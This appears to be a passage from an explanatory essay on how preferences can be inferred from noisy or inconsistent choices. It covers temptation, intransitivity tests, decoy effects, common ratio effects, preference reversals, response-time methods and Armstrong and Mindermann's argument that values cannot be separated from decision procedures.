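Lecture slides from Columbia University illustrate the formula with three dishes. Salad has a long-run utility of 4 and a temptation utility of 0. Fish has 2 and 1, and a burger has 1 and 4. Suppose Tess has these utilities and has to choose a restaurant before lunch.

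| Restaurant serves | Tess will take | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| salad | salad | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| salad, fish | salad | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| salad, burger | burger | 5 − 4 = 1 |

Tess will go out of her way to avoid the restaurant with burgers, because once there she would choose the burger, whose total of 5 is higher than the salad's 4. She would also rather avoid the restaurant that adds fish. She knows she would still take the salad there, but sitting near the fish would make her lunch less pleasant.

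Temptation that varies in strength can produce Maya's frequencies. Suppose fruit is always 3 units better than cake in long-run utility, but on 56% of days cake is more tempting than fruit by more than 3 units. She takes cake on exactly those days. A colleague whose ranking itself changes, with cake on top on 56% of days, would make the same choices at the counter. But if the canteen offered to remove the cake in advance, Maya would accept and perhaps pay for it, while her colleague would want to keep both desserts available.

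Some people do choose smaller menus for this reason. In *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices* (2018), Toussaert gave participants a tedious task and tempted them with a story that they could read during it. She first asked whether they wanted access to the story. A random mechanism then determined which menu they got, so some who had preferred not to have access got it anyway. Toussaert classified a quarter to a third of participants as people who wanted to avoid the effort of self-control, and almost all of them resisted the story when they had access to it. They resemble Tess with the fish rather than Maya with the cake. Their ranking could be inferred correctly from how often they read the story, but the effort of resisting it could not.

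Evidence that people want to restrict their own options is harder to find outside the laboratory. Lecture slides from Columbia University describe the field evidence as "arguably not much". They list informal commitments, such as New Year's resolutions and gym memberships, but note that behavioural economists created most of the formal ones, which are fairly small. StickK, a website where people sign contracts to keep their resolutions, had 329,000 commitments when the slides were written. Economists have also run field studies. Columbia University's *Temptation and Self Control* lists one of a savings product in the Philippines that restricted people's choices.

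Temptation can be common even when demand for commitment is low. People who don't foresee that they will give in have no reason to commit themselves in advance, and others may foresee it but still want to be free to change their plans. People may also make commitments for reasons other than temptation. For instance, someone may buy a gym membership simply to use the gym.

### Whether the earlier choice counts for more

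Suppose Maya pays 50 cents in the morning to have the cake removed, and at noon would pay 50 cents to get it back. Both choices are hers and both involve money, so calling the morning choice her preference and the noon choice an error seems to need a justification. Gul and Pesendorfer's model doesn't provide one, because it assumes that temptation affects choices from menus but not choices between them. A critic could equally say that the morning choice is the error, because Maya isn't hungry then and forgets how much she enjoys cake when she is.

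One reply is to look at more of her choices. If Maya picks fruit whenever she orders for tomorrow or next week, even with a slice of cake already on her tray, then she favours cake only when she can eat it immediately. This answers the objection that her morning choice depends on not being hungry, since she is hungry when she places some of these orders. It doesn't show that the orders deserve more weight than her immediate choices, because someone might plan a plain lunch for every day except today and be wrong each time about what she will find good.

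Another reply is that some people's two choices agree. Tess takes the salad when fish is available, and she also prefers a restaurant that serves only salad. She puts salad above fish both times, so we don't have to decide which choice shows her preference. But this reply doesn't apply to people who give in to temptation, and those are the only cases in which temptation makes the preferred option the less chosen one.

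Those who define preference as a ranking have a stronger reply, because they can treat both choices as evidence of what Maya judges to be better. If she still thinks at noon that a lunch ending with fruit would be better, taking cake is an error by her own standard at the time, and the morning choice needs no special authority. But if she sincerely thinks at noon that cake would be better, her ranking has changed and taking it is no error. What she says while eating the cake, and whether she regrets it when she is next hungry, would help show which is true. Someone who defines preference by choice alone cannot draw this distinction, and has only two choices to go on, made at different times from different sets of options.

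## Choices that no single ranking fits

Maya may take cake too often, but she still has a ranking that her choices fail to follow. Some psychologists have argued that many people's choices are too inconsistent to have any stable ranking behind them. Whether they are right depends on how much of the inconsistency could be noise, meaning random error or ordinary day-to-day variation.

### Circular majorities

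In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky used five gambles with similar odds to try to get people to choose in a circle. In a version with prizes updated to 2007 dollars, gamble a gives a 7/24 chance of $28.00. Each later gamble adds 1/24 to the chance of winning and takes $1.40 off the prize, so gamble e gives an 11/24 chance of $22.40. Someone who ignores a difference of 1/24 takes a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, for the larger prize each time. But the chances in a and e differ by 4/24, and if she notices that, she may take e over a, completing the circle.

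Tversky picked eight students from 18 volunteers because a preliminary test suggested that they were prone to choose this way. Each student had to pick one gamble from each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Tversky counted a student as preferring x to y if the student chose x more than half the time. He concluded that, by this standard, people could have circular preferences.

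*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) challenged this conclusion with a story. A student called Jim meets his adviser three times a week and lets her choose between two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Jim doubts her rationality until she explains that she always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught. Her ranking is therefore A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. These are the three rankings that gave Ben and his colleagues a circular majority.

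Because such a mixture of transitive rankings can violate weak stochastic transitivity, Regenwetter and colleagues use a different test, the triangle inequality:

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

This inequality is the earlier limit of 2 on the sum of the three probabilities around a circle, with P(z, x) replaced by 1 − P(x, z), so it holds for anyone whose choices follow a mixture of rankings. The adviser's choices just satisfy it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

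Another student, Bob, has an adviser who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. The adviser's majority choices rank A first, B second and C third, but no mixture of rankings can produce these percentages, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is more than 1. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that if anyone's rationality is in question, it is this adviser's. But he may have one fixed ranking, A ≻ B ≻ C, and make more mistakes when choosing between A and C than with the other pairs. That would be odd if all three places were equally easy to compare, because A and C are furthest apart in the ranking, but less odd if A and C had little in common, like the bicycle and the pony.

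Tversky's evidence looks weak by this test. Six of his eight students violated the triangle inequality somewhere, but chance could readily explain the violations of all but one. The statisticians Iverson and Falmagne had found in 1985 that only one student's violation was statistically significant even by Tversky's own standard. Regenwetter and colleagues nonetheless counted 110 later studies that still cited Tversky as having shown violations of transitivity or of rational choice.

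They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles, a second set with equal expected winnings, and a third set with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Each student made 818 choices. Of the 54 sets of results, 18 violated the inequality, but only two did so significantly, both from the same student. In a simulation, their test detected about three quarters of 1,000 patterns drawn at random from outside the permitted range, but the mild circles that Tversky was looking for could be harder to detect than random patterns.

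Counting the circles in someone's choices would be no better. Suppose she has 102 options, numbered 0 to 101, and prefers the higher number in every pair but one. Her choices contain one circle if she puts 0 above 2, but 100 if she puts 0 above 101 instead. In each case, she is one reversal away from a perfect ranking.

A person can also satisfy the triangle inequality without ever having a transitive ranking. Suppose that on two thirds of days Uma prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and on the other days she reverses all three preferences. Her preferences are always circular, but her choice probabilities match those of Jim's adviser.

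An observer could tell them apart by asking about all three pairs on the same day. Uma would always answer in a circle and the adviser never would. This works only if their preferences stay the same throughout the questioning. If their preferences changed at random between questions, each woman would answer in a circle a third of the time, since (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, points out that Regenwetter and colleagues assume every choice is a fresh draw from the person's mixture of preferences. If people keep the same preferences for a whole session, the order and combination of their answers contain evidence that the choice frequencies leave out.

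According to *Risky decision making*, several attempts to reproduce Tversky's pattern failed, but Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications and find many individuals who violate weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. People tend to choose faster when they find one option much better, so some economists have also used response times as evidence. They report circular preferences that they say no transitive ranking with noise can explain. A few people may well have circular preferences, but a circle of majorities is not enough to identify them.

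Under the probability definition, a preference is a probability of choosing above 1/2, so if someone's true probabilities form a circle, her preferences do too. Under the ranking definition, Jim's adviser has transitive preferences every day. She also has a single stable ranking if the outcomes are "a short walk" and "a long walk" rather than the names of buildings.

### Decoys

Changing rankings can explain a circle of majorities, but not why adding an inferior option sometimes makes an existing one more popular. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this effect in 1982. They asked people to choose between two products that each had a different advantage, such as a cheaper beer and a better one. They then added a decoy that was clearly worse than only one of the two. The product that was clearly better than the decoy gained share, a result now known as the attraction effect.

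Osborne and Rubinstein's camera questions have the same structure, because camera C was worse than B on both counts but had more megapixels than A. Adding C raised B's share, which violates regularity. Under the formula for recovering a distribution of rankings, the probability of C ≻ B ≻ A would have to be B's share when only A and B were offered minus its share when all three were, which is 52% − 68% = −16%.

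Mathematicians can work with negative probabilities, but these no longer describe a population of people. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice*, place mixtures of consistent choosers that allow negative weights at the top of a hierarchy of choice models. With finitely many options, such mixtures can fit any choice probabilities, so we learn nothing about the people who gave the camera answers by finding that one fits.

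The attraction effect is also a problem for the dual-system model and for Manzini and Mariotti's model of inattention. In both models, adding a new option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen unless it also changes how often people deliberate or what they notice.

A decoy could raise an option's share without changing the shopper's ranking. Suppose she ranks B above A but finds them so hard to compare that she chooses B only 52% of the time. Seeing C, a decoy that B clearly beats, might draw her attention to B's strengths, so that she mistakenly chooses A less often. But making fewer mistakes can raise only the share of the option she ranks higher. If a different decoy, one that A clearly beats, raises A's share by as much, fewer mistakes can't explain both increases, and at least one of the decoys must be pulling her away from her ranking or changing it.

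The decoy might also give her information, as the snails did in Luce and Raiffa's restaurant. A shopper who knows little about cameras could take C as a sign that 7 megapixels is normal and 6 is rather low. Her ranking of fully described cameras would then stay the same while her beliefs about A changed. This explanation is less plausible for someone who knows cameras well, so an experimenter could test it by comparing experts with beginners.

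Researchers dispute how common the effect is outside such questions. In 2014, Frederick, Lee and Baskin reported that it usually appeared when every quality of a product was given as a number, but not when people tasted a drink or judged a hotel room from a photograph. In the same year, Yang and Lynn failed to produce a reliable effect in most of their attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect requires people to notice that one option beats the decoy and to have no strong prior preference. In 2021, Trendl, Stewart and Mullett offered people a choice of films and found no effect.

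These findings limit how far the camera results generalise. A shopper who knows what she likes may have a stable ranking that decoys don't change, while one comparing unfamiliar numbers has no settled ranking. Defining preference by choice probability raises a different difficulty, because how strongly people prefer B to A then depends on the menu. B is more likely than A to be chosen from either menu, but the margin grows from 4 percentage points to 38.

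### The same gambles with smaller chances

Noise can also make people seem to change their minds when only the stakes have changed. In a problem published in 1979 by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of people chose 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000. Kahneman and Tversky then divided both chances by four, and 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. Economists call this shift the common ratio effect.

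Someone who always maximises expected utility cannot choose this way. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, dividing both chances by four also divides both expected utilities by four, so the option that was better is still better.

But suppose Wanda chooses by the logit formula with λ = 1, and has utilities of 9 for 3,000 and 10 for 4,000.

| | Expected utility of the option with 3,000 | Expected utility of the option with 4,000 | Difference | Probability of taking the option with 3,000 |
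|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chances | 9 | 8 | 1 | 73% |
| A quarter of the chances | 2.25 | 2 | 0.25 | 56% |

Wanda's ranking follows expected utility throughout. She takes the option with 3,000 less often in the second case only because less is at stake, so small errors change her choice more easily. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, argue that the common ratio effects in earlier experiments are little evidence about people's preferences without strong assumptions about noise.

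Whether the drop from 73% to 56% is evidence against expected utility depends on whether the noise is in Wanda's choices or in her utilities. Suppose she makes no errors, but her utilities for 3,000 and 4,000 change from day to day. On any day when the certain 3,000 is better than the 80% chance of 4,000, a 25% chance of 3,000 is also better than a 20% chance of 4,000. Her two frequencies should then be equal, and a drop to 56% would count against expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, regard changing utilities as the better way to combine expected utility with random choice.

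They also propose what they call the strong test, which works with either kind of noise. Under this test, a common ratio effect counts against expected utility only if the majority switches options. Wanda passes because in both cases she chooses the 3,000 option more than half the time, while Kahneman and Tversky's participants fail. Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the test to 143 earlier experiments. In 79% of them, the share choosing the safer option fell when the chances were scaled down. The majority switched from the safer option to the riskier one in 41% of the experiments, and from the riskier to the safer in 7%.

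Most of these experiments, however, record what groups choose, and the majority choice can change even if nobody's ranking does. Suppose 60 people in 100 rank the safer option higher by 4 units of utility and the other 40 rank the riskier one higher by 40. If they all choose by the logit formula with λ = 1, 59% take the safer option at the original chances. Cutting both options' chances to a quarter reduces the utility differences to 1 and 10. The first group then chooses against its ranking much more often, while the second still almost never does, so only 44% take the safer option.

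Kahneman and Tversky's result is too large for this explanation. In the logit formula, dividing the utility difference by four lowers the probability of choosing the safer option to no less than about 70% of its original value. The same limit applies to the average of any group, however much its members differ. A share of 80% could therefore fall to about 56%, but not to 35%.

One can still fit the result by allowing any kind of error, as long as each person chooses what she prefers at least half the time. Suppose 70% of people rank the safer option higher, and take it always at the original chances but only half the time when the chances are cut to a quarter. The other 30% rank the riskier option higher, but take the safer one a third of the time at the original chances and never at the reduced ones. The totals are then 80% and 35%. But this works only if reducing the chances makes the first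 group much more careless and the second perfectly careful.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that a test that allows so much error can hardly ever detect a violation. They simulated choosers whose rankings violated expected utility because they followed prospect theory, in which people weight probabilities unequally. The permissive test detected the violation in 3 of 10,000 simulations, and the strong test detected it in 9,727.

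McGranaghan and colleagues also collected choices, but their main test uses the values people state. In one task, a person names the certain amount that is as good as an 80% chance of $100. In the other, she names a prize such that a 25% chance of winning it is as good as a 20% chance of $100. Under expected utility the two amounts are equal, and a higher amount in the second task indicates a common ratio preference. In an online experiment with 900 participants, they found no systematic preference of this kind.

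Stated values can also mislead. Suppose Xavier's utility for money is its square root, so that without error he would answer $64 in both tasks. If he misjudges the utility of the gamble by 0.4, as often upwards as downwards, he answers about $58 or $71 in the first task, for an average of $64. In the second, the 25% chance magnifies the same error, so he answers about $41 or $92, for an average of nearly $67. He seems to have a common ratio preference, although his utilities follow the theory and his errors are unbiased.

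Counting how often the second amount is higher than the first avoids this problem, because Xavier's second amount is higher half the time. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that such counts can also mislead if a person's errors in the two tasks are linked in certain ways. They prove that, with suitable errors, expected utility is compatible with any average amounts and any frequency of the second amount being higher.

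The disagreement is partly about which gambles to test. Earlier experimenters mostly offered choices between gambles with similar expected winnings, whereas McGranaghan and colleagues used a wider range. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the strong test to the choices in that experiment, they found few effects, 10% in each direction. They also calculated how a chooser who follows prospect theory would choose across 3,645 combinations of prizes and chances. Only 383 produced a common ratio effect, because in most of the others one option was better by too wide a margin.

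*Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) varies the prizes and chances more systematically and reports regularities that also contradict the leading alternatives to expected utility. A Caltech seminar abstract from this line of work reports small but significant common ratio preferences and a systematic tendency opposite to the one in Allais's example. According to the abstract, this combination implies a liking for mixtures of lotteries, like Omar's.

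These choices are compatible with a stable ranking. For instance, someone who always makes the majority's two choices in Allais's example can still have a complete and transitive ranking, though not an expected utility ranking. The probability definition gives the same ranking, because under it she prefers whichever option she always chooses.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

McGranaghan and colleagues' method assumes that people have the same preferences when they state a value as when they choose. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence against this in 1971. They offered people a bet with a high chance of a moderate prize and another with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but said that the riskier one was worth more money to them, while far fewer did the opposite. These preference reversals attracted wide attention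 among economists after Grether and Plott studied them in 1979.

If someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher dollar value on the other, and neither answer is an error, no transitive ranking can fit her answers. Suppose she chooses the safer bet but values it at $4 and the riskier bet at $6. She then ranks the safer bet above the riskier bet, the riskier bet level with $6, $6 presumably above $4, and $4 level with the safer bet. A transitive ranking would therefore have to put the safer bet above itself. Many psychologists concluded that people have no settled preferences between such bets and construct them when asked. Some economists thought people did have a preference, but that one of the two questions was a biased way to measure it.

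O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, ask how much of the pattern could come from noise alone. In their model, a person has one true value for a lottery but misjudges it both when choosing and when stating a value. The errors are symmetric, so an error of any given size is as likely to be too high as too low, but they may differ in size between the two tasks.

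Suppose Viktor's true value for a lottery is $45 and the alternative is $40 for certain. His errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $10 when he chooses and $5 when he states a value. He takes the $40 in 31% of choices but values the lottery below $40 only 16% of the time. If the errors are independent, he chooses the $40 and then values the lottery above it 26% of the time (0.31 × 0.84), but chooses the lottery and then values it below $40 only 11% of the time (0.69 × 0.16). Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern, which arises here even though Viktor's ranking stays fixed.

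Noise of this kind can't lead Viktor to take the $40 in most of his choices and also value the lottery above $40 most of the time. The errors are symmetric, so most of his choices and most of his valuations will match his true preference.

A group can usually choose the certain amount but usually value the lottery higher, even if each member has a single ranking. Suppose half of the members rank the certain amount higher and always choose it, but are as likely to value the lottery above it as below it. The other half rank the lottery higher and always value it higher, but choose at random. Together, they choose the certain amount 75% of the time and value the lottery higher 75% of the time.

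O'Donoghue and colleagues collected 323 earlier experiments, 314 on preference reversals and nine that compared single choices with the same choices presented in a list. In 72% of the experiments, more people favoured the safer option when choosing than when stating values. If noise were identical in both tasks, the two shares should be equal, but the difference was statistically significant in 67% of the experiments. The researchers then relaxed the assumption of identical noise.

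| Assumptions, added one at a time | Experiments outside the range that stable preferences allow | Outside it by a statistically significant margin |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's errors are symmetric | 11% | 3% |
| Errors don't depend on what a person prefers | 16% | 9% |
| True values are spread symmetrically around their average | 45% | 20% |

Even under the most demanding assumptions, noise could account for the results of about 80% of the experiments. This means those results don't rule out stable preferences, but it doesn't show that people have them, and group shares are weak evidence either way. The two studies by McGranaghan and colleagues provided better evidence because the same people both made choices and stated values. O'Donoghue and colleagues sorted those answers into 84 sets, averaging about 815 people each.

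One test uses people whose stated value for a lottery was almost exactly the certain amount on offer. If that amount is below the average person's value for the lottery, these people have probably stated less than their true value, because an unusually low answer is likely to contain a downward error. The model therefore predicts that they will choose the lottery more than half the time, but 55% took the certain amount. When the amount on offer was above the average value, 63% took it, which is consistent with the model.

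O'Donoghue and colleagues also estimated the average preference separately for choices and for stated values, assuming that both true values and errors are normally distributed. The two averages differed significantly in about 80% of the 84 sets. But neither task made people more cautious overall. Choices were more cautious when people compared a certain amount with a lottery with two possible outcomes, and stated values were more cautious when the lottery had three. When people compared two lotteries with two outcomes each, the tasks did not differ consistently.

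This is better evidence against a stable ranking than the original reversals, because it remains after the researchers allow for more noise in one task than in the other. It is not conclusive, because the model requires the answers to be spread symmetrically and they were not. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that a false assumption about noise could also lead them to reject stable preferences.

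Defining preference by choice probability avoids the conflict, but only by ignoring the prices people put on the bets. Under this definition, someone who usually chooses the safer bet prefers it. The price she puts on the riskier bet doesn't matter, because she wasn't choosing between the two bets when she named it. Even if naming a price counts as a choice, it is a choice among amounts of money, and the definition alone doesn't connect that choice to the bets.

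### What would count against a stable ranking

A person's choices may vary because they make random errors around a fixed ranking, or because their ranking changes and they follow it without error. These two explanations rule out different patterns of choice. The table shows what each rules out for one person's true choice probabilities, assuming the amount of random error can differ between menus and tasks.

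| Pattern | One fixed ranking with random error | Changing rankings without error |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds majorities in a circle | impossible | possible |
| x over y 90%, y over z 90%, x over z 70% | possible | impossible |
| A decoy makes another option more likely to be chosen | possible only if the decoy changes the errors | impossible |
| 73% falls to 56% when the chances are divided by four | possible | possible, unless every ranking follows expected utility |
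| The certain amount wins in 31% of choices and 16% of stated values | possible | impossible |

The choices of Jim's adviser therefore give us reason to doubt that she keeps one ranking of the three places all week, but not that she has a ranking each time she chooses. Wanda's and Viktor's frequencies are evidence only against the idea that people choose without noise. Decoys are a more serious problem, because neither changing rankings nor a constant amount of random error can explain their effects. Differences between choices and stated values are also more serious if they remain after we allow for unequal noise.

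Someone could still keep a single ranking and explain the choices that don't fit it as systematic errors. A decoy may make B look better than it is, and people may focus too much on the size of a prize when they name a price. With no limit on such errors, a fixed ranking can fit any choices, even choices that always go in a circle. The claim that a person has a stable ranking can be tested only if someone also specifies which errors she makes and when, and checks this against evidence other than the choices the errors are supposed to explain. For the decoy, that could mean recording what shoppers look at, or asking them again after they have used both cameras.

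## Inferring a ranking from error-prone choices

Suppose an observer assumes that Maya has one stable ranking but sometimes chooses against it. If the observer knows only that she takes cake on 56 days in 100, he or she still can't tell which dessert Maya ranks higher. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) state the general result that, without assumptions about noise, choice probabilities reveal no preference between any two options. They present it as something specialists already knew.

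### Frequencies and averages

In one random utility model, each option has a fixed utility, which represents the person's ranking, plus noise that averages zero. Her choice probabilities show how often each option has the highest utility once the noise is added, but her ranking depends on the options' average utilities.

For example, cake might seem better to Maya by 1 unit on 56 days and fruit might seem better by 3 units on the other 44. The average difference is 0.44 × 3 − 0.56 × 1 = 0.76 in favour of fruit. If fruit seemed better by only 1 unit on those 44 days, the average would favour cake by 0.12. Her choices are the same in both cases. However rarely she takes an option, it can have the higher average if it seems better by a large enough margin on the days she takes it.

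If the noise is symmetric, as logit and probit assume, the option a person chooses more often from a pair has the higher utility. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, assume only that a person is more likely than not to choose the option she prefers. An observer offers her many randomly selected pairs and finds the ranking that disagrees with the fewest of her choices. As the number of pairs grows, this ranking approaches her own, even if the observer doesn't know how likely each error is.

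The proof needs a condition that rules out ranking all options as equally good, because that ranking fits any choices. The condition is that whenever x is at least as good as y, some option very similar to x must be strictly better than some option very similar to y. This makes sense for lotteries or quantities of goods, which can vary by tiny amounts, but not for a choice among three desserts.

Recovering utilities is harder than recovering a ranking. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that the estimated utilities can converge to the wrong function even when the estimated ranking is exactly right. This problem does not arise in several standard theories of choice under uncertainty if the options pay money and people prefer more of it.

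Maya's errors favour cake, so her choices violate the assumption behind all these methods. With enough data, an observer who relied on that assumption would become more and more confident that she ranks cake first.

### A gamble that loses most of the time

Noise can be asymmetric even if nobody is careless or tempted. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe someone choosing between a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20 and a sure payment of 1. Her utility for an amount m is m^α, where α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4. She is more cautious when α is low.

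The utility of the sure payment is always 1, and the expected utility of the gamble is 20^α / 20, or 20^(α−1). The gamble is therefore better whenever α is above 1, which happens on 40% of occasions. She takes the sure payment on the other 60%. But the average difference between the gamble and the sure payment is

(20^0.4 − 20^−0.6) / ln 20 − 1 ≈ 0.05,

so the gamble has the higher mean utility. When she is cautious, the gamble is worse by at most 0.83, but when she is bold, it can be better by as much as 2.31. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that she prefers the sure payment, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count as a mistake.

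Whether it is a mistake depends on the units of utility. Because the unit is arbitrary, we can multiply her utilities by a different positive number on each occasion without changing any of her choices. The formula m^α always gives the payment of 1 a utility of 1, while the utility of 20 varies from 3.3 to 66. We could instead divide all her utilities by 20^α, so that 20 always has a utility of 1. The gamble's expected utility is then always 0.05, and the utility of the sure payment is 20^−α, which varies with α.

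| α | Gamble minus sure payment, if u(1) is always 1 | Gamble minus sure payment, if u(20) is always 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.83 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.59 | −0.07 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 2.31 | 0.03 |
| Mean over all values of α | 0.05 | −0.05 |

On the second scale, the sure payment has the higher mean. The two options rank the same on both scales for every α, so her choices are not evidence for one scale over the other.

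Alós-Ferrer and colleagues defend the mean because in their model it equals the difference between the two fixed utilities, and they see no obvious role for any other statistic. This defence works only if a unit of utility is worth the same on a bold day as on a cautious one. They recognise the same issue when the choices come from different people, because the mean then measures total utilitarian welfare and requires utilities to be comparable between people.

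One could avoid comparing units by asking only which option is better on more occasions. By this standard, the sure payment ranks higher on any scale. But her ranking would then match the order of her choice probabilities, so it would make no sense to say that she usually chooses against it.

### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest measuring how long people take to choose. People generally decide faster when one option is much better. Psychologists have found this pattern in judgements about which of two numbers is larger and in choices between favourite colours, and economists have found it in choices involving risk and delay. The method assumes that the time a person takes on each occasion depends only on the size of the utility difference at that moment, and always falls as the difference grows. The observer doesn't need to know by how much it falls.

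Suppose Maya takes less than two seconds exactly when the difference between the desserts exceeds some amount d. The observer can then count her cake choices under two seconds to learn how often cake is ahead by more than d, and count her fruit choices under two seconds to learn how often fruit is ahead by more than d. Repeating this for every time limit compares differences of every size in both directions, which shows whether the noise is lopsided. Here are two possible records of Maya's 100 days.

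| Days on which she chose within | Cake, first record | Fruit, first record | Cake, second record | Fruit, second record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 12 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| 2 seconds | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 seconds | 48 | 36 | 42 | 40 |
| any time | 56 | 44 | 56 | 44 |

In the first record, cake is chosen more often than fruit at every time limit. Differences of any size in favour of cake are therefore more common than equally large differences in favour of fruit, so the average must favour cake. In the second record, fruit is chosen more often among the quick choices, but cake is chosen more often overall. The average could favour either, so the observer should draw no conclusion.

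In general, if a person chooses x over y with probability p, the method reveals a preference for x when

F_y(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × F_x(t) for every time t,

where F_x(t) is the share of her choices of x that she makes within time t, and F_y(t) is the same for y. If her choices come from any model with symmetric noise, including logit and probit, this test always recovers her ranking. It also does so for a standard model in psychology, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one of the options.

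Since the condition covers all time limits, however long, it can reveal a preference for the option a person chooses less often only indirectly, through transitivity. If fruit passes the test against yoghurt, and yoghurt passes it against cake, then Maya ranks fruit above cake, even if she chooses cake more often when offered only those two.

Response times can also distinguish between the two scales in the gamble example. If the person's speed depends on differences on the first scale, her fastest choices are all of the gamble but she chooses the sure payment more often overall, so the test gives no answer. If her speed depends on differences on the second scale, she chooses the sure payment more often than the gamble within every time limit, so the test reveals a preference for the sure payment. This gives the observer a reason to use one scale rather than the other, but it doesn't show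 that the scale her speed depends on also correctly measures how good the options are for her.

An observer who assumes symmetric noise can use response times to rank options that a person has never had to choose between. Suppose a customer chooses fruit over cake 80% of the time. If the noise is symmetric around the true gap between them, the noisy difference is below zero 20% of the time and more than twice the true gap equally often. The occasions when it is more than twice the gap are the fastest quarter of his fruit choices. If he makes that quarter within 1.5 seconds, he takes 1.5 seconds when the difference is exactly twice the gap.

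The customer also takes fruit over yoghurt 75% of the time, so the relevant fraction of those choices is the fastest third (25% divided by 75%), all made within 1.2 seconds. Because this is shorter than the corresponding time for fruit over cake, the gap between fruit and yoghurt must be larger, so he ranks cake above yoghurt. A Fechner model would give the opposite ranking, because under that model the 80% implies a larger gap than the 75%. Using response times allows for the possibility that fruit and yoghurt are harder to compare than fruit and cake.

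Researchers have tested the link between speed and strength of preference on preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. If biased pricing causes these reversals, they should be most common when the two bets are nearly equal in value, so the choices involved should be slow. Alós-Ferrer and three co-authors found in 2016 that these choices were slow. Economists relied on the same link when they used response times to argue that some people have circular preferences.

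The link fails if people are fast for other reasons. In the dual-system example, Maya takes fruit whenever she deliberates but usually takes cake when she chooses automatically. If her automatic choices are quick and her deliberate ones are slow, she will have chosen cake more often than fruit within any time limit, and the method reveals a preference for cake even though she ranks fruit first. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies complicate the interpretation of response times. Their method allows for lopsided noise, but not for a habit that makes her quick to take the dessert she ranks lower.

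### When the decision procedure is unknown

So far, the observer has assumed that Maya tends to choose what she values, apart from noise. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They are interested in computer programs that learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any observer. They suppose that the observer already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, and wants to divide that behaviour into the person's values and the procedure that turns those values into actions.

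Ben takes fruit whenever he can, and takes cake over yoghurt. At least three explanations fit everything he does.

| What Ben values | How he decides |
|---|---|
| fruit most, then cake, then yoghurt | he takes the option he values most |
| yoghurt most, then cake, then fruit | he takes the option he values least |
| nothing | he follows a fixed list: fruit, cake, yoghurt |

The third procedure fits whatever values we attribute to Ben, because it doesn't depend on them, so any values are compatible with any behaviour. Offering Ben more desserts wouldn't help the observer infer his values, since the observer already knows what he would choose from every menu.

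Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't rule out the second and third explanations, even though most people would reject them as needlessly odd. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For any explanation that fits Ben's behaviour, running this program produces a complete description of what he does. A few more lines can turn that description into a fixed list that ignores his values. Alternatively, a few lines can assign a value of 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else, and add the rule that he maximises value. These artificial explanations are therefore never much more complex than the simplest one.

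One can also take a sensible account of Ben's values and his way of deciding, and reverse both by adding a minus sign to each. The new account is almost the same length and predicts the same behaviour, but it implies that he hates fruit.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of a person would be considerably longer than the artificial ones, because it would have to describe each bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their evidence is informal, such as the fact that cultures differ in how they explain the same behaviour. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity doesn't distinguish an account from its opposite.

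Their result depends on the programming language. They concede that it is false in some contrived languages, such as one that represents the right account by a single symbol. Accounts of "almost the same length" can also differ greatly in probability. If each extra binary digit makes an account half as probable initially, ten extra digits make it about a thousand times less probable. But the theorem doesn't establish which of two opposite accounts is shorter. An observer who favored the shorter one would need a reason to trust the language that made it shorter.

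Another response is to collect other kinds of evidence. Ben could tell the observer that he likes fruit, but someone who dislikes fruit and always states the opposite of his values would say the same. The observer could also watch a newcomer try each dessert and gradually settle on fruit, but this fits someone learning to get what he dislikes as well as someone learning to get what he wants. In each case, the evidence favours the ordinary explanation only if the observer assumes something about how people speak or learn.

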